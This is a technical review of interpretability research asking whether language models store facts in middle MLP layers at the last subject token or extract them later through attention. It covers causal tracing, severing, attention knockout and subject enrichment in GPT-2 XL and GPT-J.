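# Causal tracing of factual recall: are facts stored at the last subject token, or looked up later by attention?

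## What causal tracing measures, and two readings of its result

In research on language models, factual recall means completing a sentence with true information that the sentence does not contain. For example, GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The answer has to come from the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every prompt. Researchers usually split such a fact into a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is located in) and an attribute (Seattle).

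*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding the parts of a model's computation that matter for its answer. Meng and colleagues scrambled the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored small pieces of the original computation to see which ones brought the answer back. Pieces from the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name accounted for much of the recovery. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that the model stores its facts there. On another reading, the layers at that token mainly build up a description of the subject, and the model picks out the attribute later and somewhere else.

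### Tokens, hidden states and layers

GPT-2 XL and the models that followed it are transformers. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Needle" becomes "Need" and "le", so the last subject token of "The Space Needle" is the fragment "le". Each token starts out as a vector, its embedding, and passes through a stack of layers: 48 in GPT-2 XL, 28 in GPT-J, a 2021 model that many of the same experiments used. The vector that the model holds for a token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. Each layer changes it by addition:

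new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

After 20 layers, a hidden state is the sum of the embedding and 40 contributions, two from each layer. A layer can remove part of that sum only by adding something that cancels it.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Its output is W₂ σ(W₁ x), where x is the vector it reads, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and σ is a nonlinear function. Only attention moves information between positions, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues point out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Each attention head computes how strongly one token draws on each of the others, applies a learned linear map (the output-value map) to what it reads, and adds the result to the receiving token's vector. So if the subject's name affects the prediction at the end of the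 prompt, at least one head must have carried information about the subject there.

In GPT-style models, the hidden states at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones. The last subject token is therefore the first position at which the whole name is available. The hidden states at "le", the last token of "Space Needle", are identical whether the prompt continues with "is in downtown" or "opened to the public in", so the MLP layers there have no information about which property the prompt concerns. This holds only when the subject comes before the relation. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) also uses prompts like "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", where the relation comes first and can affect how the model processes the name.

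### Three runs of the same prompt

Causal tracing runs the model three times. In the clean run, the model reads the original prompt, and the researcher records its activations (the hidden states and the attention and MLP outputs). In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens only. Meng and colleagues used Gaussian noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings and drew ten samples for each prompt. Much weaker noise left the clean and corrupted runs too similar to give a readable trace, so the noise has to be large. The third run starts from the noisy embeddings again, but the researcher replaces the activation at one chosen token and layer with its value from the clean run, and the model then computes everything downstream.

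Two differences summarise the outcome, where P is the probability of the right answer in each run:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The total effect is the drop in probability caused by the scrambling. The indirect effect, or restoration effect, is the part of that drop that restoring one activation reverses. Both terms come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a cause's influence among the intermediate variables it works through. Total effects vary widely from fact to fact, so *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) divides the indirect effect by the total effect. The result is 0 when restoration has no effect and 1 when it fully recovers the clean probability.

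For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", Hase and colleagues report a probability for "Seattle" of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring some activations at "le" raised the probability to 0.60 (an invented figure), the indirect effect would be 0.60 − 0.001 = 0.599, or about 65% of the total. The other 35% would not necessarily belong to some other place, because shares for different places need not add up to 100%. Different places often lie along the same route. For example, the hidden states at "le" after layers 15 and 16 contain mostly the same information, so restoring either one brings most of it back.

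The result also depends on which kind of activation the researcher restores. A hidden state is the sum of everything accumulated at a token so far, and each MLP output is only one term of that sum. Restoring one MLP output in GPT-2 XL did almost nothing, so Meng and colleagues restored ten consecutive ones at a time, from four layers below a central layer to five above it. A peak "at layer 17" on such a plot therefore reflects the combined effect of restoring layers 13 to 22. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that restoring single MLP layers had minimal effect in Llama-based models, and it also used a ten-layer window.

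Tracing a window of several layers at once can produce a peak even where no single layer has a large effect. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. With a ten-layer window, the trace had two peaks, at layers 0 to 8 and 18 to 25. When MLP layers were traced one at a time, none in either range had an effect above roughly 0.03, and the later peak came from many small, redundant contributions. LLaDA's layers may divide the work differently from GPT-2 XL's, but a window combines the effects of several layers in both models.

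A trace can detect only what differs between the clean and the corrupted run. It therefore largely misses components that work the same way for any subject, such as those that lead the model to expect a city after "in the city of". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that this limit applies to all methods that copy activations from one run into another. The paper generally recommends replacing the subject with a different real one ("The Louvre is in" for "The Colosseum is in") rather than adding noise, because the researcher then knows exactly what has changed.

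### Three meanings of "stored"

When people say that a model stores a fact at a certain place, they may mean that the attribute can be read from an activation there. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the city from the hidden state. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) stresses, that information may have no influence on the model's answer.

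A second meaning is that certain weights produce the attribute from the subject. These could be W₁ and W₂ in some layer, or the output-value map of some head. For example, they might take in a representation of the Space Needle that contains nothing about Seattle and output something that specifies Seattle. This meaning is closest to what "memory" ordinarily suggests.

The third meaning is that the answer depends on this place. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two easily confused tests. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer, while putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the model needs the clean one. A model with two redundant routes to "Seattle" could recover the answer through either, so it would not depend on any one route.

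Causal tracing tests dependence, specifically whether restoring an activation is enough to recover the clean probability. Meng and colleagues mention a limiting case that shows how little this can imply about storage. Restoring the last layer's hidden state at the final token of the prompt recovers the clean probability completely, because the model computes its prediction from that vector. If a prompt about the Space Needle's location ends in "of", the information has reached that word by the last layer, but the model doesn't store it there.

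Such a place is a carrier, meaning that needed information passes through it, whether or not anything is computed there. A computing component has weights that produce information its input did not contain in that form. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" and contains a clear case of each. An attention head, the carrier, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer, the computing component, turns the combination into "Prize". The roles are harder to assign in a real network. A large restoration effect does not show which role a component plays, because the restored activation includes the results of everything that fed into it during the clean run.

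The meanings are easily confused, even in careful work. Hase and colleagues present a plot of tracing results as showing where GPT-J stores 652 facts, but later in the same paper they describe tracing as a way to learn where representations carry information. In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims with the methods behind them and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the method allows. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. One of their recurring examples is the use of "encodes" to describe the result of an experiment that copied activations.

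### From activations to weights

A model computes new activations for each prompt and then discards them, while its weights persist, so a permanent fact would have to be stored in the weights. All three runs of a causal trace use the same weights and differ only in their activations.

So restoring the MLP outputs of layers 13 to 22 can bring back "Seattle" without showing that the weights of those layers hold the fact. That conclusion also requires that the attribute was not already present in the layers' input, and that their output specifies the attribute rather than just identifying the subject more clearly. The second premise is more doubtful because the experiment adds no noise to the words "is in the city of". If the restored activations convey only that the subject is the Space Needle, a later component that maps landmarks to cities could still supply "Seattle". The restoration effect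 would then be large even though the fact was in the later component's weights.

Meng and colleagues say that the trace implicates the MLP layers in recall, but they do not treat it as sufficient on its own. They run a separate experiment on how facts are stored in the weights, in which they rewrite a weight matrix and check whether the model's answers change accordingly. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead hold the prompt fixed and copy the weights of one component at a time into a base model from a version of it with further training. If the new ability partly transfers, that is some evidence that the component's weights implement it. They studied instruction following, so the result has no direct bearing on facts, but their reason for intervening on weights applies to facts too, since a component can look critical in activations because it gathers or amplifies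 signals from earlier components.

### The two readings

Meng and colleagues proposed the storage reading, in which middle-layer MLPs take in an encoding of the subject at its last token and output memorised properties of that subject. Attention in the higher layers then copies the accumulated result to the final position.

Geva and colleagues proposed the extraction reading after experiments that blocked attention between chosen positions. On this reading, early MLP layers enrich the hidden state at the last subject token until it holds many attributes of the subject. Information about the relation reaches the final position first, and attention heads in the upper layers then use it to extract the one attribute needed to complete the prompt, often through subject-attribute mappings in their own weights.

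In both readings, the MLP layers at the last subject token are essential, and attention moves the result to the final position. The extraction reading also places facts in the MLP layers, since Geva and colleagues hold that factual associations are spread over the early MLP layers as well as present in attention heads. Because the relation comes after the subject in a prompt like the Space Needle one, both readings need a later step that selects the city rather than the opening date or the architect. Meng and colleagues refer to properties in the plural, and they say little about how the model chooses among them.

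The two readings disagree about whether the attribute is already in usable form when attention reads it. If the hidden state at the last subject token, "le", already contains "Seattle" in that form, an attention head only has to copy it, and the weights that matter most are in the MLP layers. If the hidden state is closer to a detailed description of a landmark, the head's output-value map has to get "Seattle" from that description, and part of the fact is in that map. We would expect a 65% restoration effect at this token in either case.

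By 2026 the usual summary combined parts of both readings. Hochman and colleagues describe earlier work as holding that the early MLP layers store the knowledge and load a subject's attributes onto its last token, which the final position then queries for the attribute it needs. They also object that "retrieval" is ambiguous, since it could mean a gradual build-up over many layers or the point at which the hidden state first holds enough information for the model to answer correctly. If retrieval is gradual, the fact may not enter at any single layer.

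## The storage view: MLP layers at the last subject token hold the facts

The storage view rests partly on a description of MLP layers as memories, which researchers already had by 2022. Causal tracing then suggested where in GPT-2 XL such a memory might supply facts.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, took the MLP formula W₂ σ(W₁ x) apart neuron by neuron. ("Feed-forward layer" is another name for an MLP layer. Mor Geva later led the work behind the extraction reading as well.) Each neuron has two vectors of weights: a row of W₁, which they call its key, and a column of W₂, which they call its value. Leaving out a constant term, the layer's output is a weighted sum of all the values:

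MLP(x) = σ(x · k₁) v₁ + σ(x · k₂) v₂ + σ(x · k₃) v₃ + …

The dot product x · k₁ is large when the input resembles the first key. In the model they studied, σ turns negative numbers into zero, so a key whose dot product with the input is negative contributes nothing. For example, if a layer has only three neurons and the input's dot products with their keys are 2.0, −1.5 and 0.1 (invented figures), the output is 2.0 v₁ + 0.1 v₃, almost entirely the first value. If k₁ matched the model's encoding of the Space Needle and v₁ pushed the prediction towards "Seattle", this pair of vectors would store the fact in the strict sense, because the weights would produce the attribute from the subject.

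Geva, Schuster and colleagues looked for such pairs in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer. They sampled ten keys per layer and found the 25 sentence beginnings that best matched each key. Graduate students in language processing then found at least one recurring pattern for each of the 160 keys. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial. For example, one key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, the patterns were more often topics, such as television shows.

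The evidence about values was weaker. The researchers converted each value into a prediction by multiplying it with the matrix that the model uses to choose its output word, then checked whether the top word matched the one that followed the key's best-matching example. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. Agreement rose to 3.5% in higher layers, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. The successes they list are mainly patterns of wording. For example, one value in layer 15 predicted "part", and its key responded to text like "owing in large". The experiment did not test whether a key for a subject comes with a value for its attribute. The low agreement in the lower layers also does not show that the values there hold no information because, as the researchers point out, those layers may represent words in a form that the output matrix cannot read.

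A single neuron also rarely determined a layer's output. Typically, 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons were active at once, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual value. Meng and colleagues therefore had some reason to analyze the whole layer instead of single neurons. They treat the whole pattern of neuron activity, σ(W₁ x), as one key, the whole MLP output as one value, and the second matrix, W₂, as the memory.

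A single matrix can store many such pairs. Suppose that the Space Needle produces the activity pattern k_A and the Louvre produces k_B, that both patterns have length 1, and that they are at right angles to each other. Then the matrix

W₂ = v_A k_Aᵀ + v_B k_Bᵀ

returns v_A when multiplied by k_A, because k_Aᵀ k_A is 1 and k_Bᵀ k_A is 0. Real activity patterns overlap, so each lookup also returns small amounts of other values, and the best available matrix is the one with the smallest total squared error. Computer scientists had described linear memories of this kind in 1972. Meng and colleagues assume that training leaves W₂ close to such a solution, and they use that assumption to work out how to edit it.

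*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the MLP formula, W₂ σ(W₁ x). But any layer of this form can be written as a sum of weighted values, whatever it has learned, so the formula doesn't show which layers supply facts or at which token. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to investigate this.

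### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

To find facts that GPT-2 XL gets right, they first had the model continue sentences from CounterFact, a dataset they compiled for the paper, always taking the most probable next token. They kept a text if it named the right attribute before any other capitalised word, and cut it off just before the attribute. They then drew 1,000 of these prompts at random.

GPT-2 XL gave the right token an average probability of 27.0% on these prompts, which can be enough to make it the most probable of tens of thousands of tokens. Adding noise to the subject reduced the average to 8.47%. Meng and colleagues give the average drop, which they call the total effect, as 18.6 percentage points. The table shows how much of that drop different restorations reversed, with shares calculated from their figures.

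| What they restored | Where | Average gain (percentage points) | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state, layer 15 | Last subject token | 8.7 | 47% |
| Ten MLP outputs, centred on layer 17 | Last subject token | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 | 9% |
| Ten attention outputs, centred on layer 32 | Final position | 8.0 | 43% |

Meng and colleagues call the middle layers at the last subject token the early site, and the last layers at the final position the late site. They had expected the late site, since the model has to assemble its prediction there, but the early site was a new finding. Restoring a single vector there, several words before the end of the prompt and with more than half of the network still to run, recovered almost half of the lost probability.

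The two sites also differ in which type of layer matters more. At the last subject token, the MLP effect is about four times the attention effect, while at the final position attention matters more. These effects can be compared because the MLP and attention windows are equally wide. We would expect this pattern if, as the storage view holds, MLP layers retrieve the fact at the last subject token and attention carries it to the final position.

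Averages over 1,000 facts understate how sharp the effect is for a single fact, because the best place to restore varies between facts. When Meng and colleagues picked the best window of MLP outputs separately for each prompt, the probability rose to 23.6% on average, more than four-fifths of the way back to the clean value. Picking the best of many windows after seeing the results inflates this figure somewhat. Still, for a typical fact, restoring some run of ten MLP outputs seems to nearly recover the answer.

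Meng and colleagues tested whether the early site is an artefact of the noise. The last subject token is also the last token they scrambled, so clean activations there might matter simply because everything after them is intact. When they also added noise to the token after the subject, the effects shrank a little, but the peak stayed at the last subject token. Changing the distribution of the noise also left the overall pattern in place.

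Integrated gradients, which estimates an activation's influence from how steeply the output responds to small changes in it, gave the storage view less support. On the same prompts, it produced scattered maps that highlighted neither the last subject token nor the middle MLP layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that tracing is the more informative method, but the disagreement could equally have meant that the tracing result was unreliable. Later work makes that possibility less worrying. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced four newer models and found an early MLP site in all of them. Their own gradient-based method and an experiment that disabled MLP layers both pointed to the same site.

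The last subject token is not decisive for every fact. When GPT-2 XL predicts the maker of Windows Media Player, the important activations are at "Windows". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric they are at "Mitsubishi", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died they are at "Madame". In one low-confidence case, no part of the subject's name stood out, and the prediction that a musician played the piano seemed to come from the word "performing" in the prompt. The first two exceptions fit the storage view well enough, since "Windows" alone identifies Microsoft and the lookup can happen before the rest of the name. "Madame" is harder to explain, because a title that thousands of women shared cannot identify one of them. The model probably predicted a French city because the title was French. It may therefore predict some of the 1,000 "known facts" correctly without having stored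 them.

### Freezing the MLP outputs

Meng and colleagues designed a further experiment to test whether the MLP layers at the last subject token compute something or only carry information about the subject. They call it severing, and it works as follows:

1. Run the prompt with a noisy subject and record every MLP output at the last subject token.
2. Run it again with the same noise, and insert the clean hidden state at that token after one chosen layer.
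3. In every later layer, replace the MLP output at that token with the one recorded in step 1. The MLP layers there can no longer respond to the clean state.
4. Compare the restoration effect with the effect of inserting the same clean state without freezing anything.

After the final layer, the hidden state at "le" is the sum of three parts:

state at the end = inserted state + later attention outputs + later MLP outputs

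Severing restores the clean hidden state at the last subject token but holds the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Clean states restored in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those restored in the higher layers kept most of it. Meng and colleagues place the change in the middle layers, at around layer 18. When they froze the attention outputs at that token instead, no comparable gap appeared.

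Freezing the MLP outputs between layers 5 and 30 removed nearly all the effect of inserting a clean state after layer 5. If the middle MLP layers only passed information along, freezing them would have had little effect, because the clean state would already contain whatever the later heads need, and layers add to the state without overwriting it. So the clean state at layer 5 is useful mainly as an input, which the MLP layers above it have to transform before attention at the final position can use it. A clean state from layer 30 already includes the outputs of the middle MLP layers, and it works without further MLP processing.

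Meng and colleagues therefore took the result as evidence of computation. Below the middle layers, the hidden state serves as a key, and above them it contains the value the key retrieved. This improves on the plain trace, which cannot separate an MLP layer's input from its output in this way. It remains open whether the middle layers produce the attribute or only a fuller description of the subject.

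The pattern held in individual prompts as well as on average. For typical facts, freezing the MLP outputs eliminated the effect of the early layers but not that of the later layers. For Mitsubishi Electric, clean states again had a decisive effect at "Mitsubishi" but not at "Electric".

### The localized factual association hypothesis

Based on these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that each middle MLP layer takes in an encoding of the subject and "produces outputs that recall memorized properties about that subject", that these outputs accumulate, and that attention in the high layers copies the sum to the final position. They call this storage view the localized factual association hypothesis.

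The hypothesis is that a particular range of middle MLP layers, rather than attention, stores the association, and that the model retrieves it while processing the last token of the subject's name. For the Space Needle, the lower layers combine "Space", "Need" and "le" into an encoding of the landmark at "le". The middle MLP layers respond to that encoding by adding what the model has memorised about the landmark, including its city. After "is in the city of", attention retrieves the city from "le".

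The tracing results support the copying step less than they support the rest of the hypothesis. They show that attention matters at the final position, but not that it only copies information there. Meng and colleagues took the idea of copying from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which described attention heads that copy information from one token to another.

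Meng and colleagues also conjectured that the order and choice of the middle layers have no additional importance, so any middle MLP layer could store any given fact equally well. They based this on a finding by Zhao and colleagues (2021) that the layers of BERT, an earlier language model that reads text in both directions, can be reordered with little effect on its behaviour. This support is indirect at best, since the finding comes from another kind of model and did not concern individual facts. The conjecture is easy to test, though, because if it is right, a researcher should be able to write a new fact into a single middle layer. Meng and colleagues tried to do this with ROME, the editing method in the same paper.

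A memory of this kind works in only one direction. If the subject is the key, then "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate entries, because the second sentence starts from a different subject. Meng and colleagues describe the associations they edited as directional in this sense.

### GPT-J and its early attention

Several of the same researchers repeated the experiments on GPT-J in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the editing method MEMIT. They used 501 facts that the model predicted correctly, with the same type of noise and the same ten-layer windows. They again found strong MLP effects at the last subject token and strong attention effects at the final position.

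Severing gave a similar result. Freezing the MLP outputs produced a large gap in the lower layers, which shrank after layer 8. The researchers chose layers 3 to 8 as the critical range. In a 28-layer model, this is relatively earlier than the "middle" of GPT-2 XL, where the MLP effect peaked around layer 17 of 48. The MEMIT paper also shifted the emphasis of the hypothesis from a single layer that could hold a fact to a range of layers that produce recall together, each adding part of the memory to the hidden state.

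In GPT-J, unlike GPT-2 XL, restoring attention outputs in the very first layers at the last subject token also had a strong effect. The original tracing paper had reported this in both GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX, and had suggested two possible explanations. Attention weights might play a larger part in storing facts in these models, or the models might have to process the subject's name in one or two concentrated steps because they have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL.

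Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues favoured the second explanation. They argued that early attention identifies the subject's name and combines its tokens into one representation at the last token, which the MLP layers then use to look up the memories. Their evidence was that freezing the MLP layers at the last subject token changed the restoration effects, but freezing attention there did not.

This explanation is plausible, because the model has to combine "Space", "Need" and "le" before it can begin a lookup, and only attention can move information between tokens. But the severing result adds little evidence for it. The experiment restores the clean state only at the last token, so the other tokens of the name are still noisy. Early attention at "le" therefore gathers mostly noise from them even when it isn't frozen, so freezing it can make little difference. The test works much better for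 the MLP layers, because their only input is the state at their own token.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran into a similar problem in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, a later replication that repeated restoration and severing on 17 models. The GPT and LLaMA models followed the MLP pattern. In models based on Qwen, restoring early attention had a larger effect than restoring MLP outputs, yet severing that attention made almost no difference. Choe and colleagues concluded that severing does not suppress attention well enough to measure its contribution. When they instead set the outputs of each type of layer to zero, early attention did matter in those models. Park and Jo also found an early attention effect in a larger Qwen model, but it was secondary to the MLP site.

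## The extraction view: attention heads pick the attribute out of an enriched subject

The tracing results did little to test the storage view's account of what attention does when it brings the subject's information to the final position. Geva and colleagues studied that step using CounterFact prompts that the model completes correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. They counted the first token of the answer as the attribute, so "Wash" stands for "Washington". They blocked connections in an intact run, whereas causal tracing restores activations in a damaged one.

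### Attention knockout

An attention head gives each visible token a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight on token c = exp(score of c) / sum of exp(score) over all visible tokens

Attention knockout stops one token from attending to another at a given layer by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity in every head. The blocked token's weight is then 0, because exp(−∞) is 0. For example, if a head's scores from the word "of" to three tokens are 2, 1 and 0 (invented figures), the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Blocking the first token raises the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27. A knockout therefore removes what the head would have taken from the blocked token and also increases what it takes from the others.

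Geva and colleagues blocked the final position from attending to the subject's tokens in a sliding window of layers, nine wide in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. A 60% cut would lower the probability of "Seattle" in the earlier example from 0.923 to about 0.37. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut the answer's probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers.

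Information from the relation therefore reaches the final position before information from the subject, as the extraction view requires. This held even for prompts that mention the relation first.

Geva and colleagues also tested which subject tokens matter. When they blocked every subject token except the last in GPT-2 XL, the model usually made the same prediction. When they blocked the last one and left an earlier one visible, the probability of that prediction typically fell by 50% to 100%. This is good independent support for the early site that causal tracing found, because the experiment adds no noise to the name.

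Part of the 60% has little to do with the subject, however. In these models, blocking the first token of a prompt hurts the prediction whatever that token is, perhaps because many heads attend to it by default when no other token is relevant. In "Beats Music is owned by", the first token belongs to the subject, so a subject knockout blocks it too. When Geva and colleagues left the first token visible, the largest drop shrank from 60% to 40%, which is probably a fairer estimate of the subject's own contribution. The two peaks remained, so the order of events doesn't depend on this artefact.

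Information can also bypass a knockout. If the final position cannot attend to "Music" at layers 25 to 33, it may already have received the information at layer 20, or it may get it through "owned", which comes after the name and can attend to it. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this leakage and blocked several layers at once to limit it. They also note that the connections they found critical remain so even if some information leaks around them.

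Models also partly compensate for damage. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues disabled one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, also on CounterFact prompts. In their examples, disabling an earlier attention layer made attention layer 20 contribute more to the model's original answer. However, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) still found a small but noticeable loss after removing single heads from Pythia-1B, a small open model.

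Compensation may explain why blocking the relation's tokens at only one layer of GPT-2 XL made no significant difference. Geva and colleagues suggest instead that the model processes the relation over several layers. Either way, a small knockout effect is weak evidence that a connection is unimportant, but a large one is fairly good evidence that it matters.

### What builds up at the last subject token

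The last subject token passes through many layers before the final position reads it. To see what its hidden state contained, Geva and colleagues converted the state into tokens with the model's output matrix and looked at the 50 highest-scoring ones. For Iron Man at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens at layer 25 were mostly irrelevant ("Jr", "era", "Architects"), but by layer 35 they included "NHL", "Rangers" and "Oilers".

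They call this build-up subject enrichment and measure it with the attributes rate:

attributes rate = number of top-50 tokens in the subject's candidate set / 50

To build the candidate set, they retrieved 100 Wikipedia paragraphs for each subject and kept those that contained its exact name, about 58 on average for GPT-2 XL's subjects. They split these into tokens and dropped duplicates, common words and tokens of fewer than three characters, which left about 1,150 tokens per subject.

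In both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the attributes rate at the last subject token rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It was much lower at the first subject token, the token after the subject and the final position. Tokens drawn at random from the models' vocabularies of about 50,000 would score about 2%. The embeddings of the subject's name do not explain the result either. The average embedding of a subject's tokens scored 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, and the best single token in each name averaged 19.3% and 28.6%.

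However, the candidate set includes any word Wikipedia uses near the subject's name, so a high rate shows that the hidden state encodes the right topic, but not that it specifies any particular fact. The top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

Geva and colleagues also warn that vocabulary projection, which converts a hidden state into words, only approximates what the state contains, especially in early layers. The attributes rate could therefore rise partly because the states become easier to read this way, rather than because they contain more information. They doubt that this explains the whole trend, because the rate keeps rising in the last few layers, where the approximation is better.

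*InversionView* (2024) objects more broadly that the conversion suits only components that act directly on the model's output. The hidden state at the last subject token affects the output mostly through heads that read it later, so it need not be in a form the output matrix can decode.

One way around this problem is to use the model itself to decode the state. *Patchscopes* (2024) takes a hidden state, such as the one at "States", inserts it in place of "x" in the prompt "The largest city in x", and checks whether the continuation names the right city. If it does, the state contains enough information for the model to find the attribute. But the layers after the insertion still run and may help, and the two readings disagree about whether later layers contribute to finding the attribute.

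Next, Geva and colleagues looked for the source of the enrichment. They set the outputs of ten consecutive MLP layers at the last subject token to zero and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Removing early MLP layers lowered the rate by about 88% on average, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. Removing an early layer also disrupts the input to every later one, so the 88% drop reflects how much the enrichment depends on early MLP layers and may overstate how much of it they write themselves.

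Some individual neurons do write relevant words. Geva and colleagues took the neurons that contributed most to the MLP outputs in the first 20 layers and converted their value vectors into words. For the hockey player Brett Hull, a neuron in layer 4 promoted "Hockey" and "NHL". For Beats Music, which Apple owns, one in layer 20 promoted "Apple" and "iPod". They found these cases by hand and did not measure how common such neurons are. Most of their examples also concern topics, such as hockey, that would fit thousands of players.

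These findings also support placing facts in the early MLP layers, so the main disagreement with Meng and colleagues is about what attention does next.

### Extraction events at the final position

Geva and colleagues compare the final position, once it contains information about the relation, to a query to the subject's hidden state. They hypothesised that attention retrieves the attribute itself. To test this, they converted the output of each attention layer at the final position into words and counted an extraction event whenever the top word was the model's eventual answer.

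At least one attention layer produced the attribute in 68.2% of queries in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J. This happened mainly in the upper layers, where blocking attention to the subject also harmed predictions most. MLP layers at the final position produced the attribute about half as often, in 31.3% of queries in GPT-2 XL and 41% in GPT-J. Sometimes an attention layer had already produced the attribute, but in other queries only MLP layers did, so both kinds of layer can extract attributes.

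The test is strict because the attribute has to beat every other token. An attention layer that lifted "Seattle" into second place would fail, even if it made the right answer possible. But the test is lenient about individual heads. An attention layer's output in GPT-2 XL is the sum of 25 heads, so several could pass it together even if none strongly favoured the attribute. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) also found that some heads extract the same attributes whatever relation is queried.

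Geva and colleagues repeated the count while blocking the final position from reading various tokens. The table shows how many queries still had an extraction event in an attention layer.

| Tokens blocked from the final position | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| The subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Everything except the subject | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Everything except the last subject token and the final position itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |
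| Everything except the final position itself | 32.9% | 24.8% |
| Everything except the first token | 0% | 0% |

In GPT-2 XL, the last subject token and the final position together were enough to reach about two-thirds of the normal extraction rate, which fits the idea of a query and an enriched subject quite well. In GPT-J, they were enough to reach less than half, so other tokens seem to carry more of the information there.

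### The 30.2% that remains without the subject

When attention to the subject was blocked, 30.2% of the GPT-2 XL queries still had an extraction event. If attention takes the attribute from the subject, blocking the subject should have stopped extraction.

Part of the explanation is probably leakage. When the final position could attend only to itself, the rate in GPT-2 XL was 32.9%, slightly higher than with only the subject blocked. A vector that contained information only from the word "of" could hardly produce the right city, company or language for a third of the prompts, so the final position must have received the necessary information at layers that the knockout left open.

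In these cases, an attention layer applies its map to what is already at the final position and writes the attribute again, perhaps more strongly. The test counts this as extraction even though the layer has read nothing from the subject. Such repeats may also partly explain why GPT-2 XL queries averaged 2.15 extracting layers in the normal run.

For other queries, the model may not need to know the subject. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined the same 1,209 queries for shortcuts. When they replaced each subject with a word like "He" or "It", GPT-2 XL's original answer was still among its ten most probable tokens in 355 cases (29%). In 175 cases, including 20 of those 355, the model could have guessed the answer from the sound of a person's name.

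That makes 510 queries that may not involve recall of a specific fact. The 29% is close to the 30.2% of queries that kept their extraction events, but this could be a coincidence because ranking in the top ten is a loose criterion.

Saynova and colleagues then built new sets of prompts that separate recall from guessing. A prompt counted as recall only if its subject had a much-visited Wikipedia page and the model ranked the right answer among its top three for at least five phrasings, with no sign of a shortcut. When they repeated the knockout on GPT-2 XL, blocking the subject cut the answer's probability by about 80% for recall and 40% for unconfident guesses, but made almost no difference for confident answers about made-up names.

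The 60% that Geva and colleagues found therefore probably averages over prompts that depend heavily on the subject and others that hardly do. Attention also extracted the attribute more often in the recall prompts than in the original sample, which strengthens the extraction view for the facts it is meant to explain.

The result for made-up names is harder to interpret. GPT-2 XL gave "Japan" as the citizenship of the fictional Hirashima Hideyoshi, which it could only have inferred from the name. Either most answers in this group came from the wording of the prompt, or information about the name reached the final position through other tokens.

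### From rank 1,000 to rank 1

Extraction events alone are compatible with the storage view, because a head that only copied "Seattle" would also produce them. So for each event, Geva and colleagues checked where the attribute ranked in the subject's hidden state when attention read it. The average rank was 999.5, whereas an extraction event by definition has the attribute at rank 1 in the attention output. A head that passed the subject's state on unchanged would keep hundreds of tokens ranked above the attribute, so something in the attention layer must raise the attribute above them.

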